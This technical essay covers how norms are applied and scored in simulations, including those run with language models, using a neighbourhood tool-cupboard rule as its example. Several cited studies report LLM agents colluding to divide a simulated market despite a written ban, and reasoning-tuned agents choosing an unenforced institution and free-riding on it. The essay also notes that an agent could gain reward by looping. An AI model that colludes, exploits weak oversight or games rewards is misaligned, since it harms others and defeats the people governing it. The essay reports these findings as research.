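There are three common ways to put a norm into a simulation:

- A *blocked* norm makes the forbidden action impossible. Researchers on multi-agent systems call this regimentation.
- A *punished* norm leaves the action possible, but a violation that someone detects has a consequence, such as a fine.
- An *announced* norm is only text. The simulated people read it and choose what to do.

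*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes regimented norms, which prevent violations while somewhat reducing the agents' autonomy, from regulated norms, which allow violations and may attach sanctions to them. The announced norm is a regulated norm with no sanctions. It needs its own name here because it is the easiest kind to build with a language model, since you just add a sentence to the prompt.

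Suppose neighbours return 60% of tools within three days when there is no rule, and the three methods raise this to 100%, 80% and 70%. If a return scores +0.5 and a tool that stays out scores −0.5, the results are as follows.

| | Returned within three days | Alignment degree | Gain over no norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 60% | 0.1 | |
| Blocked | 100% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Punished | 80% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
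| Announced | 70% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The norm, the value, the judge and the street are the same in every row. A researcher who applies the norm by blocking late returns and one who applies it by announcing the rule will disagree by a factor of four about how much the norm helps, even though neither has made a mistake.

Blocking violations is the simplest method to analyse and often the least realistic. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, gives the duty to return library books within two weeks as an example of a norm that nobody can enforce by blocking. The cupboard rule has the same problem, because you can stop people from taking a tool but can't make it impossible for them to keep it too long. The paper also describes a less drastic method, which is to undo a bad result after it occurs. To forbid throwing a six, for example,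 you can ban dice, or you can let people throw and cancel the sixes. In the cupboard case, banning loans would end late returns. Cancelling late returns would require a neighbour who collects every overdue tool on the third evening, and that neighbour would have to be part of the simulated street.

Blocking can be defined mathematically in two ways. Grossi and colleagues delete the forbidden transition and leave the rest of the path's history alone. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, delete every path that contains a violation. The difference hardly matters in their work, which doesn't attach probabilities to paths, but it does matter for an average. Suppose careful neighbours take half the loans and return 90% of them on time, and careless neighbours take the other half and return 30% on time, which gives the 60% above. If we discard every path with a late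 return, 60 of every 100 loans remain, and careless neighbours have only 15 of them, or a quarter. The simulated rule then seems to have cut their access to tools, although it doesn't restrict who may borrow. Someone who discards the rollouts that break a rule and averages the rest will get this result without noticing.

Punishing brings in more numbers. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a standard condition for deterrence:

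$$p \cdot S \geq G$$

where $p$ is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, $S$ is the expected loss from the penalty and $G$ is the gain from the violation. If keeping the drill for another week saves Omar a €10 rental and the neighbours notice half of all late tools, the fine has to be at least €20. A €5 fine costs him €2.50 on average, and he would do better to keep the drill.

This is why a blocked norm isn't quite equivalent to a punished norm with a detection probability of 1, although Montes and Sierra suggest it can be treated as one. With certain detection and a €5 fine, Omar still comes out ahead by keeping the drill. Grossi and colleagues explain that perfect enforcement changes the payoffs so that violating the norm becomes irrational, but violation remains possible.

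The size of the fine can matter as much as the wording of the norm. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a 10-kilometre road that no car should occupy for more than 35 minutes, with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. A driver who obeys the limit takes at least 40 minutes and so misses the objective. If the fine is lowered to €5, more drivers speed and meet the objective. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows that the order in the cupboard table doesn't always hold. If a norm works against its purpose, stricter enforcement gives it a lower alignment degree.

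Someone also has to punish violations. When Grossi and colleagues add enforcers to their model, they need further norms that require enforcers to punish violations, and then some way to make the enforcers comply. On the street, Lena has to knock on Omar's door and ask for five euros, and she may prefer to let it go. If the simulator generates her behaviour too, then $p$ is a result of the simulation instead of being set in advance. Each visit also adds a transition. If each of the 20 late loans in 100 leads to a visit that scores 0, the pooled average falls from 0.3 to $30/120 = 0.25$, even though access to tools is no worse.

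### When the text of a rule is the only enforcement

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a norm that was only announced with one whose violations were punished. In their simulated market, language models ran two firms that chose each round how much to produce of two goods. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, each specialising in one good. The researchers graded every run from 0, meaning no more specialisation or concentration than competing firms would show in equilibrium, to 4, meaning severe collusion. They ran 90 simulations per condition across six pairings of models.

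With no rule, the average grade was 3.1 and half of the runs showed severe collusion. Adding a written ban on collusion to each firm's prompt brought no reliable improvement. A system that issued warnings, fines and suspensions based on public market data lowered the average grade to 1.8 and the share of runs with severe collusion to 5.6% (five of 90). This system punished firms but never blocked or changed the quantities they chose.

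The contrast is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fines. Firms in the punished condition also received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties and how to return to good standing, so they got far more text than the firms with the ban. The firms were also maximising profit, and the ban could only reduce it. Neighbours who care what Lena thinks of them may respond more to an announcement than these firms did, but whether simulated neighbours respond as real ones do needs to be tested.

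A written norm can also describe enforcement that doesn't exist. In an experiment in *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents deliberated to set their own rules for a game in which players contribute to a common pot. One group adopted a minimum contribution with shortfalls "automatically adjusted", but the program didn't adjust them. The agents read the rule and decided whether to comply, so the rule seemed to block violations but was only announced. By contrast, under one rule produced by an external search, each player was to spend a token on punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10 in the previous round, and the game let players do this.

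A language-model simulator can also turn a norm that the researcher meant only to announce into one that is enforced by punishment or blocking. If the cupboard door has a notice that late tools "will be collected", the simulator may well write a collection into the next state, even though nobody on the real street has volunteered to collect anything. The researcher can avoid this by stating who collects the tools, or that nobody does.

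### Acts that the wording may or may not cover

The taxes in the closed worlds never raised questions of interpretation, because a program applied a rate to a number. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists tax computations and deadline calculations among the parts of law that suit formal checking, and contrasts them with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the open texture of rules. Hart's example is a rule against vehicles in the park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart called the clear cases the core of settled meaning and the uncertain ones the penumbra.

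Whether the drill has been "returned" can be unclear. Omar might hand it straight to Lena, bring it back without the battery, or bring it back on the third evening and take it out again a minute later. "Within three days" is clearer, but applying it takes information that a written state may lack. Alechina and colleagues point out that, for norms with deadlines, one can't tell from a state alone whether it violates the norm, because that depends on the path that led there. "Omar has the drill" could describe a borrower who is on time or a week late. Either every state has to record when the loan began, or whoever applies the rule has to see the whole path.

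The referee is the person or model that decides what the rule covers, and its reading of the rule can change the result by as much as the method does. Suppose the simulation blocks late returns, and 20 of 100 borrowers bring the tool back for a minute and take it home again. If the referee accepts this as a return, the rule does not block it, but the judge still scores it −0.5 because nobody else had a chance to use the tool. The alignment degree is then $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, the same as for fines. If the referee treats it as one long loan and blocks it, the alignment degree is 0.5.

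In Hart's account, judges use discretion to settle penumbral cases. In a text simulation, a language model exercises this discretion, and the early evidence on how well models do so is mixed. In the experiments on legal wording that *Speaking of Language* (2026) reviews, the strongest models were less sensitive to the framing of the question than smaller ones, and their readings correlated to some degree with human judgments. But they still sometimes gave implausible answers when they had to say yes or no, which a model must do at every step to apply a blocked norm.

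*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers two partial remedies, both of which showed initial promise at making interpretations more consistent. Prompts can prescribe a method of interpretation, as legal canons do for judges, and a refinement procedure can rewrite a rule until different readings of it agree more often. But rewriting a rule changes the norm under test. If the neighbours post the original sentence, they can't rely on an estimate for the improved version to predict its effects.

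Precedent may be more useful. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) emphasises that past decisions guide new ones in Hart's system, so a rule becomes more definite as cases accumulate. A researcher can use precedent in the same way by giving the referee a short list of rulings, such as "handing a tool to the next borrower counts as a return", and applying it to every path in every run. Otherwise the referee may treat the same act as a violation in one rollout and as acceptable in the next, and some of the variation in the results will come from the referee. When a ruling could go either way, the researcher can calculate the alignment degree under both versions.

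### What people do instead

Alechina and colleagues have to assume that blocking leaves at least one possible path. In a text world, the difficulty is instead that an unlimited number of actions always remain. Blocking defection in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the player only cooperation, but if Omar can't keep the drill, he might return it, report it lost, swap it for an older one or take out the motor.

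The simplest treatment is to drop the forbidden actions $F$ and scale up the rest:

$$\pi_N(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{1 - \pi(F \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \notin F$$

One way to apply a norm in a text world is to draw an action, discard it if it breaks the rule, and draw again. This assumes that people who would have broken the rule will now behave like those who wouldn't have. Suppose that without a rule against keeping a borrowed drill, 60% of borrowers return it, 39% keep it and 1% report it lost. Blocking the 39% leaves 60 returns for every lost report, so about 98% of drills come back. But people who wanted to keep the drill are probably the most likely to claim they lost it, so this estimate is probably too high.

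Suppose instead that a share $x$ of the 40% who would have kept a tool report it lost once keeping it is impossible, and that the judge gives −1 to a lost tool. The alignment degree is then

$$0.5(1 - 0.4x) - 0.4x = 0.5 - 0.6x$$

If half of them do so, the result is 0.2, no better than announcing the rule. If more than two thirds do, it falls below 0.1, which is worse than having no rule. The row for the blocked norm in the cupboard table is calculated with $x = 0$.

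A researcher could also let Omar try to keep the drill and have the simulator describe how he fails. Omar is then annoyed in the next state, whereas redrawing his action leaves no trace of the attempt. Actions on a real street can't be redrawn, so the failed attempt is usually closer to what people would experience. It also allows for cases where someone ought to break the rule. *Governing Governance* (2017) objects to regimentation partly because it ignores exceptional circumstances, such as a driver who speeds in an emergency. If Omar is using the drill to fix a burst pipe on the third evening, a simulation that makes lateness impossible can't show how the rule harms him.

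The norm may also put people off borrowing. Suppose 100 neighbours each need a tool. Without a rule they all borrow, and the average is 0.1. With a fine, 50 decide that it isn't worth the risk, and the other 50 return 80% of their tools on time. The average over loans is 0.3, as before. But if the judge gives −0.2 to someone who needed a tool and went without, the average over everyone who needed one is

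$$\frac{50 \times 0.3 - 50 \times 0.2}{100} = 0.05$$

The rule looks three times better than no rule if the paths start with Lena holding the drill, but half as good as no rule if they start with her needing it. The paths should start with her needing it, because the value is access.

Which agents stay under a norm can matter as much as how many stay. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents choose between an institution that punished free-riders and one without enforcement. Agents built on models tuned for reasoning systematically chose the institution without enforcement and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the sanctioning one and cooperated. Comparing average behaviour in the two institutions would therefore attribute to the sanctions a difference that came partly from which agents had joined each one.

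### The world without the norm

The street gets an alignment degree of 0.2 with the announced rule and 0.1 with no rule, so 0.2 overstates what the rule achieves. A rule that borrowers must sign for tools in blue ink would probably also get about 0.1. Neighbours return most tools anyway, so any estimate of what the norm contributes needs a comparison world in which everything else is the same.

Sierra and colleagues use the untaxed prisoner's dilemma as their baseline, which is easy in a closed world because the modeller can set the tax to zero. Even there, the choice of baseline affects the result. Montes and Sierra allow unregulated agents to exchange money, but in their baseline nobody does. They therefore measure the equality that taxes add against a static society, and the gain might have been larger or smaller if the agents had traded with or robbed one another.

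In a text world, it's harder to say what "no norm" means, because a language model may write characters who follow ordinary manners even when the prompt gives no rule. Suppose the announced rule gives a return within three days 70% of the time. A prompt that doesn't mention a time limit might give 60%, while one that says "keep tools as long as you like" might give 50%, so the rule's gain is 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the comparison. The prompt that doesn't mention a limit is the better comparison if the neighbours have never discussed the matter, but if the cupboard already has a notice, it's better to compare the rule with that notice.

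A street where a rule has just been repealed is different again, since habits may persist. *PAVE*'s model of rule-breaking assumes that an authority's deterrent effect outlasts its enforcement, but *PAVE* notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews tested whether compliance recovers after enforcement ends.

The judge has to apply the same three-day cut-off in both worlds, even though nobody on a street without the rule would call a tool late. It should also score access to tools, not obedience. If a judge who has read the rule lowers the score of late returns to −0.7 because they break it, the announced norm gets $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.14$, and its gain over no norm shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04. The simplest precaution is to hide the rule from the judge and, as far as possible, remove mentions of it from the states the judge compares.

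### What to report with an estimate

A norm's text and a number aren't enough for someone else to interpret the result or repeat the calculation. A usable report on the announced version of the cupboard rule would contain the following.

| Item | Cupboard rule, announced |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Return borrowed tools within three days" |
| Method | Announced; every borrower has read it |
| Enforcement | Nobody checks or collects, and there is no fine |
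| Rulings on unclear cases | Handing a tool to the next borrower is a return; taking it out again at once is not |
| Start of each path | A neighbour needs a tool and has not yet decided to borrow one |
| Comparison world | Same street and prompt, with no mention of a time limit |
| Judge | Scores access to tools without seeing the rule |
| Result | 0.2 with the rule, 0.1 without it |

For a punished norm, the enforcement row would give the chance of detection, the penalty and the person who imposes it. For a blocked norm, it would record whether the simulation replaces a forbidden action with a newly sampled one or describes a failed attempt, and how often people did something worse instead.

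## How the length of the path changes the result

Simulating the cupboard rule also requires deciding when each path stops. Sierra and colleagues stopped after ten transitions, as did Montes and Sierra, who justify the choice as computationally convenient. But the length of the path affects how large the alignment degree can be, and sometimes which of two norms has the higher degree.

### Why the scores along a path cancel

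The strict-equality scores in the prisoner's dilemma cancelled along each path. The same happens whenever the preference score is a difference of grades, $\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = u(s') - u(s)$, where $u(s)$ grades how well state $s$ does on the value. Along a path $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_l$ the scores add up to

$$[u(s_1)-u(s_0)] + [u(s_2)-u(s_1)] + \cdots + [u(s_l)-u(s_{l-1})] = u(s_l) - u(s_0)$$

Each grade in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last survive. The path's average score is therefore

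$$\frac{u(s_l)-u(s_0)}{l}$$

Preference scores must lie between −1 and 1, so no two states can differ in grade by more than 1. The alignment degree over a path of $l$ steps must then lie between $-1/l$ and $1/l$. It can't exceed 0.1 at ten steps or 0.01 at a hundred, however good the norm is.

In the tax society, the best equality norms remove almost all inequality, yet their alignment degree is only about 0.03, which looks negligible to anyone who expects a scale from −1 to 1. These norms raise the equality grade from 0.34 to 0.95 in ten transitions. The grade runs from −1 to 1, so differences have to be halved to fit the range of a preference score. Half of the rise is 0.305, and dividing by ten gives about 0.03. If the grade then stayed at 0.95 for another 90 transitions, the alignment degree would drop to 0.003.

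Dividing by $l$ doesn't affect the comparison between norms with the same horizon, because it shrinks the differences between them and the sampling noise by the same factor, unless a researcher uses a fixed threshold for ties. In the prisoner's dilemma where one player always cooperates, the incremental tax beat no tax by 0.003 over ten rounds. After a hundred rounds, the players' shares would be much the same, but the margin would be 0.0003. A researcher who treats anything below 0.001 as a tie would rank the tax above no tax after ten rounds but call them tied after a hundred. Reporting the total change, $u(s_l)-u(s_0)$, avoids this.

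### Scores that do not cancel

For strict equality, $u$ is 1 minus the gap between the players, and the result depends on the value we choose for the initial gap, which is undefined. If we set it to 0, as in the earlier check, the players start equal and can only become less equal, so every alignment degree over ten rounds lies between −0.1 and 0. If we set it to 1, every result rises by 0.1, so no norm can score below 0. The ranking is the same either way because all the norms share a starting state.

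When relative-gain scores, $(x'-x)/\max(x',x)$, are added along a path, the sum depends on the intermediate totals as well as the first and last. A player whose total goes from 3 to 6 to 12 scores 0.5 twice, for a sum of 1.0, while a player who goes directly from 3 to 12 scores 0.75. If the first player's total then falls from 12 to 3 in one step, that step scores −0.75, which leaves a sum of 0.25 even though the total is back where it started.

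The 1/l limit doesn't apply to such a score. A total that doubles every round scores 0.5 each time, so its average is 0.5 over any number of rounds. A total that starts at zero and grows by the same amount each round scores 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, which averages 0.29 over ten rounds and 0.05 over a hundred.

Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, prove that the logarithm of the ratio is the only symmetric, additive and normed measure of relative change. The log change from 3 to 12 is about 1.39, which equals the sum of the changes from 3 to 6 and from 6 to 12. But 1.39 is outside the permitted range, and the log change from 0 to any positive amount is infinite. Someone who wants a relative score in which the intermediate values cancel has to limit how rich or poor a player can be and then rescale the log change.

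Relative gain also depends on the starting totals. If everyone starts with nothing, the one-third tax should tie with the untaxed game on every path, for the same reason as under strict equality. But Sierra and colleagues rank the untaxed game higher in two of their cases. Starting each player with a few units would produce such a difference, but they don't report the starting totals.

### Harm followed by repair

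Because changes along the path cancel out, a harm followed by a full repair scores zero. Suppose fair access on the street is at 0.8, falls to 0.2 when Omar breaks the drill, and returns to 0.8 when he replaces it. The two steps score −0.6 and 0.6, so the average is 0, the same as if the drill had never broken. If Lena missed her Saturday job in the meantime, the average reflects that only if the final state still records the loss and the judge counts it.

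In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, designers want this property. They often use reward shaping, which adds a small reward for progress towards a goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it is the discounted difference of a fixed grade for each state. An agent then can't gain by walking away from the goal and back. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves that, around any closed loop, the undiscounted gains and losses are equal, and each is half of the total movement. An agent could therefore collect reward by going in circles if only the gains counted.

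A judge of norms can make the same mistake. If a language model scores breaking the drill at −0.4 and replacing it at 0.6, each cycle adds 0.2. A norm under which Omar breaks and replaces the drill fifty times in a hundred transitions would get an alignment degree of 0.1, ten times the limit for scores that cancel over a cycle. A researcher can test for this by giving the judge a few loops, such as a tool that goes missing and turns up again, and checking whether the scores in each loop add up to about zero.

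### One event, two sentences

As with the feud over the drill, a simulator may describe the same events in one transition or several. When the intermediate scores cancel, the average change is the total change divided by the number of transitions. Suppose Omar hands Lena the drill and fair access rises from 0.2 to 0.6. As one transition, this averages 0.4. If the simulator describes Omar's promise to bring the drill round in one transition and the handover in a second, the average is 0.2, even though the street ends up the same.

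A fixed number of transitions creates a second problem, because the two versions can stop at different times. Without a rule, the simulator might cover a whole day in each transition, so ten transitions take ten days. With a rule and a fine, it might use separate transitions for the reminder, the knock on the door and the payment, and reach only day four. The researcher would be comparing the street on day four under the rule with the street on day ten without it. Using the total change corrects for splitting events into more transitions, but not for the missing six days.

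### When the horizon reverses the ranking

Two norms for the cupboard could work at different speeds. Norm A requires borrowers to return every tool the same evening. Tools come back at once, but after a while people stop putting their good ones in the cupboard. Norm B asks borrowers to book tools on a shared calendar, which takes time to catch on. If we measure fair access relative to the start, so that $u(s_0)=0$, the grades might look like this:

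| | $u$ after 2 steps | Alignment degree | $u$ after 10 steps | Alignment degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm A | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Norm B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

At two steps, norm A has an alignment degree of 0.20 and norm B has 0.05. At ten steps, norm A has 0.01 and norm B still has 0.05. If the grades change linearly between these points, norm B overtakes norm A between the fifth and sixth steps, so a researcher using a five-step horizon will recommend norm A and one using a six-step horizon will recommend norm B. Norm B's alignment degree is the same at two and ten steps, even though access improved five times as much by the tenth step as by the second, because the measure is a rate of improvement per step.

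Switching to the end-state measure doesn't help, since it would also put A first at two steps and B first at ten.

### Ways to set the horizon

A fixed number of steps is the simplest choice and the easiest to repeat, but in a text world it means little unless the size of a step is also fixed.

It is usually better for every path to cover the same span of time. For example, the researcher can tell the simulator that each transition covers one day, run every path for thirty days, and check the dates in the text. Days on which nothing happens score 0, which is correct. The span has to be long enough for the norm to have an effect, since a two-day path can't contain a late return under a three-day rule. It should also suit the decision. If the neighbours will review the rule after a month, they need to know what happens in that month, and most of them don't need a longer forecast.

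Another option is to stop the path when the matter is settled, for example when the drill is back and nobody is waiting for it. This avoids padding the path with irrelevant events, but it leaves out whatever happens afterward, such as Omar's reluctance to lend Lena his ladder. Some quarrels never end, so the path also needs a maximum length. If paths stop at good moments, the result also depends on how they are averaged.

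Imagine a street where access goes up or down by 0.1 at each step with equal chance, so that nothing improves on average. We stop as soon as access is above its starting level, or after three steps. Half the paths stop after one step with a gain of 0.1. The other half run for three steps and end, with equal chance, at 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 or −0.3. The expected total change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.1-0.1-0.1-0.3) = 0$$

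Pooling all the transitions, as in the original definition, also gives 0. Averaging within each path first, as Barez and Torr do, divides the early gains by one and the later results by three. This gives about 0.033, so a norm that does nothing would look helpful. If paths stop when things go well, researchers should pool the transitions or report the total change.

Discounting counts later changes for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the score of the $d$-th transition gets weight $\gamma^{d-1}$, and the sum becomes

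$$\sum_{d=1}^{l}\gamma^{d-1}\left[u(s_d)-u(s_{d-1})\right] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{d=1}^{l-1}\gamma^{d-1}u(s_d) + \gamma^{l-1}u(s_l) - u(s_0)$$

The weights on the grades of $s_1$ to $s_l$ add up to 1, so the discounted sum is a weighted average of the grades of the states the path reaches, minus the starting grade. It doesn't shrink as the path gets longer, unless someone divides it by $l$. The broken drill also lowers the sum, since with $\gamma=0.9$ the harm scores −0.6 and the repair only 0.54. However, someone has to choose $\gamma$, and that choice can reverse a ranking just as the choice of horizon can.

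Giving the distant future more weight, as Sierra and colleagues suggest, can produce a negative score for a norm that improves the street if the weights are applied to transitions. If each transition counts 10% more than the one before, norm A's discounted sum over ten steps is about −0.10, although the street ends up better off than it started. The norm's slow decline comes after its quick gain, so the decline gets more weight. Weighting the grades themselves is a better way to emphasize distant states.

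Montes and Sierra mention grading every state a path visits and taking the average or the minimum. The average reflects both how good the states were and how long they lasted, so a week without a drill lowers it even if the drill comes back. The minimum shows the worst moment, which suits a value like safety, but it can fall and never rise as a path gets longer. Neither shrinks automatically in proportion to $1/l$.

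The following results are for norms A and B, again with straight lines between the known grades.

| How the path is scored | Norm A | Norm B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 2 transitions | 0.20 | 0.05 | A |
| Average over 10 transitions | 0.01 | 0.05 | B |
| Average grade of the 10 states reached | 0.245 | 0.275 | B |
| Discounted sum over 10 transitions, $\gamma=0.8$ | 0.26 | 0.22 | A |
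| Discounted sum over 10 transitions, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.21 | 0.33 | B |

The average grade favours A at every horizon up to nine and B only at ten, because it includes A's good early days. No method in the table is neutral between a quick benefit and a lasting one. Publishing the curve of $u$ over time for each norm is most informative, because readers can calculate any of these figures from it. The later part of the curve is less reliable, since a simulator's errors tend to build up as it runs on its own output.

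The discounted score used in reward shaping, $\gamma u(s')-u(s)$, is no use for comparing norms on long paths. Its discounted sum over a path of length $l$ cancels to $\gamma^l u(s_l) - u(s_0)$, and the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. Every long path from the same start therefore has nearly the same total, whichever norm produced it. This is also why shaping doesn't change what a reinforcement learner should do. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* both discuss the problems that finite paths cause.

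*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that when training stops after a fixed number of steps, the leftover term depends on where the agent ends up, so the best behaviour with the extra reward may not be the best without it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the standard remedy of setting the grade of every final state to 0. Someone comparing norms needs to keep those grades, because they distinguish one norm from another.

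### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Any finite horizon leaves out the consequences that come after it, and the philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that these are nearly all of the consequences. He was criticizing consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. The alignment degree is also based on the consequences of norms, so his argument applies to it.

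MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out an argument that we can foresee only a tiny fraction of the consequences of our actions. Some actions affect which people will ever exist, and these have vast effects that nobody can trace. Many important actions are of this kind, and many trivial actions help to cause these important ones.

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help. A three-day rule that sends Omar to Lena's door on a Thursday evening could also change which children are conceived.

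Greaves rejects the traditional view that an act's effects fade with time, because the number of people affected grows from one generation to the next. She also rejects the traditional view that the good and bad effects cancel out, using the theory of random walks. If each effect is as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. She concludes that we can't be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

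She replies that we should choose by expected value instead. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value.

This reply suits the alignment degree well, because an average over paths estimates an expected value. Suppose a rule raises fair access by 0.05 by day ten, and for the next hundred days chance events push access up or down by 0.02 a day with or without the rule. By the end, these random changes typically add up to a shift of about 0.2 on each path. If we compare one path with the rule and one without, the path with the rule ends with higher access only about 57% of the time. But the expected difference is still 0.05, and a researcher can estimate it accurately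 by averaging enough paths. The extra hundred days add only noise, so the researcher might as well stop at day ten.

Lenman objects that giving the two stories equal probability relies on the principle of indifference, which fails when we can divide up the possibilities in several ways. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Hardly anyone would reject equal odds for a coin they know nothing about, and she thinks precisely matched stories are just as clear a case. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues more modestly that we can't justify the principle independently but would have to give up all practical rationality without it.

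Other replies may be right to defend consequentialism, but they don't help much with measurement, and the neighbours still have to choose a rule. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, claims that the cluelessness argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that what matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it.

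*Clues for Consequentialists* is more useful here. It argues on statistical grounds that we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the effects of a single act. A norm is meant to produce a pattern of action, in this case across hundreds of loans, so we are more likely to have this kind of knowledge about a norm than about one trip across the road.

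Greaves calls the harder cases complex cluelessness, where we have real reasons to expect large long-term effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving people bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume that they cancel. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

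The cupboard example has a small version of this problem. A strict rule might teach people to return things, which would help with every other shared item on the street for years. It might also replace goodwill with rule-following, so that neighbours stop doing favours that no rule requires. Extending the paths from ten days to a thousand wouldn't settle which effect is larger, because the simulator's assumptions about habits and goodwill would determine the answer.

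Greaves explores, but doesn't commit to, the idea that someone in this position should hold a set of probability functions instead of one. On the most permissive rule she considers, an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. A researcher can do something similar by running the long paths under each assumption about goodwill that the neighbours find plausible. If norm B leads under all of them, the long-term dispute doesn't affect the choice. If each norm leads under some of them, either is acceptable by that rule, and the neighbours could reasonably choose based on the first month.

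## Sampling paths with a language model, step by step

Once a researcher has chosen a horizon and a way to apply the norm, language models can generate the paths. An agent model chooses what each neighbour does, a simulator writes what happens next, and a judge scores the change. One language model can fill all three roles, with a different prompt for each. The example here uses the announced version of the cupboard rule, with ten transitions of one day each.

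### The procedure

1. Draw a starting situation from a prepared set, such as "The drill is in the cupboard. Omar wants to put up a shelf tonight, and Lena will need the drill on Saturday." The set should contain each kind of situation about as often as it occurs on the street.
2. Give the agent model the situation as Omar knows it, along with the notice on the cupboard door, and ask what Omar does next.
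3. Check the action against the norm. An announced rule only needs a record of whether the action breaks it. For a blocked or punished rule, the program also carries out whatever enforcement the researcher has specified.
4. Give the simulator the history so far and the action, and ask for the situation one day later.
5. Give the judge the earlier and later situations, without the rule, and ask for a preference score for fair access.
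6. Return to step 2 with the new situation until the path has ten transitions.
7. Repeat from step 1 until there are $x$ paths, then add up all the scores and divide by $10x$. The result is the alignment degree.
8. Calculate a confidence interval, treating each path's average as one observation.
9. Run everything again from the same starting situations without the notice, and subtract the second result from the first to get the relative alignment.

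Step 4 is where an open-ended environment differs most from a closed one. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes the simulator as a language model that samples

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t)$$

where $d$ describes the environment, $h_t$ is the history so far, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted result. The prediction then joins the history, and the agent responds to it. What the agent observes may be only part of what changed. Deleting a file, for example, can alter a computer without producing any informative output. On the street, Omar might quietly lend the drill to his cousin on day two. If the written situation leaves this out, the simulator may put the drill back in Omar's hall on day three. The researcher can guard against this by having the simulator keep a list of facts that the neighbours can't see and passing it along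 from step to step.

In step 8, the ten scores from one path depend on each other. If Omar and Lena quarrel on day two, that affects the next eight scores. Treating 3,000 paths as 30,000 independent transitions therefore gives the wrong interval, which will be too narrow if bad days tend to follow bad days.

Step 9 reuses the starting situations because some are harder than others under any rule. Suppose path averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 both with and without the rule. The difference between two unrelated paths then has a standard deviation of 0.28. If sharing a starting situation gives the two paths a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation falls to 0.2, and the researcher needs half as many pairs for the same precision.

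No published study appears to have run the whole procedure, but a few come close. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) add a one-sentence rule to every simulated agent's profile. They run the same world with and without the rule, and average the paired differences over many combinations of model and wording. Across four worlds, 12 of their 23 rules had a 90% interval entirely on the predicted side of zero. But the rules describe attitudes, such as disliking being in a minority, and the researchers score one collective outcome for each run instead of the gain at each transition.

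*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) searches for natural-language rules that keep a society of language-model agents stable over a fixed horizon. *LLM Economist* (2025) tries out tax policies on language-model agents and compares the resulting social welfare.

Liu and colleagues also found that different wordings of the same aversion to inequality could move the outcome in opposite directions, and that moving a sentence within the profile could change its effect. The wording of the rule can stay fixed, because the neighbours will post one particular sentence. But the situations and Omar's character could be described in other words, so a researcher should run the procedure with several versions of each.

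### Asking for a score

The judge in step 5 can compare the two situations and score how much better or worse the later one is, from −1 to 1. Or it can rate each situation separately from 0 to 1, and the program subtracts the earlier rating from the later one.

A direct comparison fits the definition of Sierra and colleagues, whose preference score takes a pair of states. It is also better at catching small changes. If Omar returns the missing drill bits, a judge who rates one situation at a time may give 0.7 both before and after. Separate ratings are more consistent, because the intermediate ratings cancel in the path's total if the program stores each one and reuses it for the next transition. A mistake in an intermediate rating then has no effect on the total. Separate ratings need 11 calls for a ten-step path, while direct comparisons need 10.

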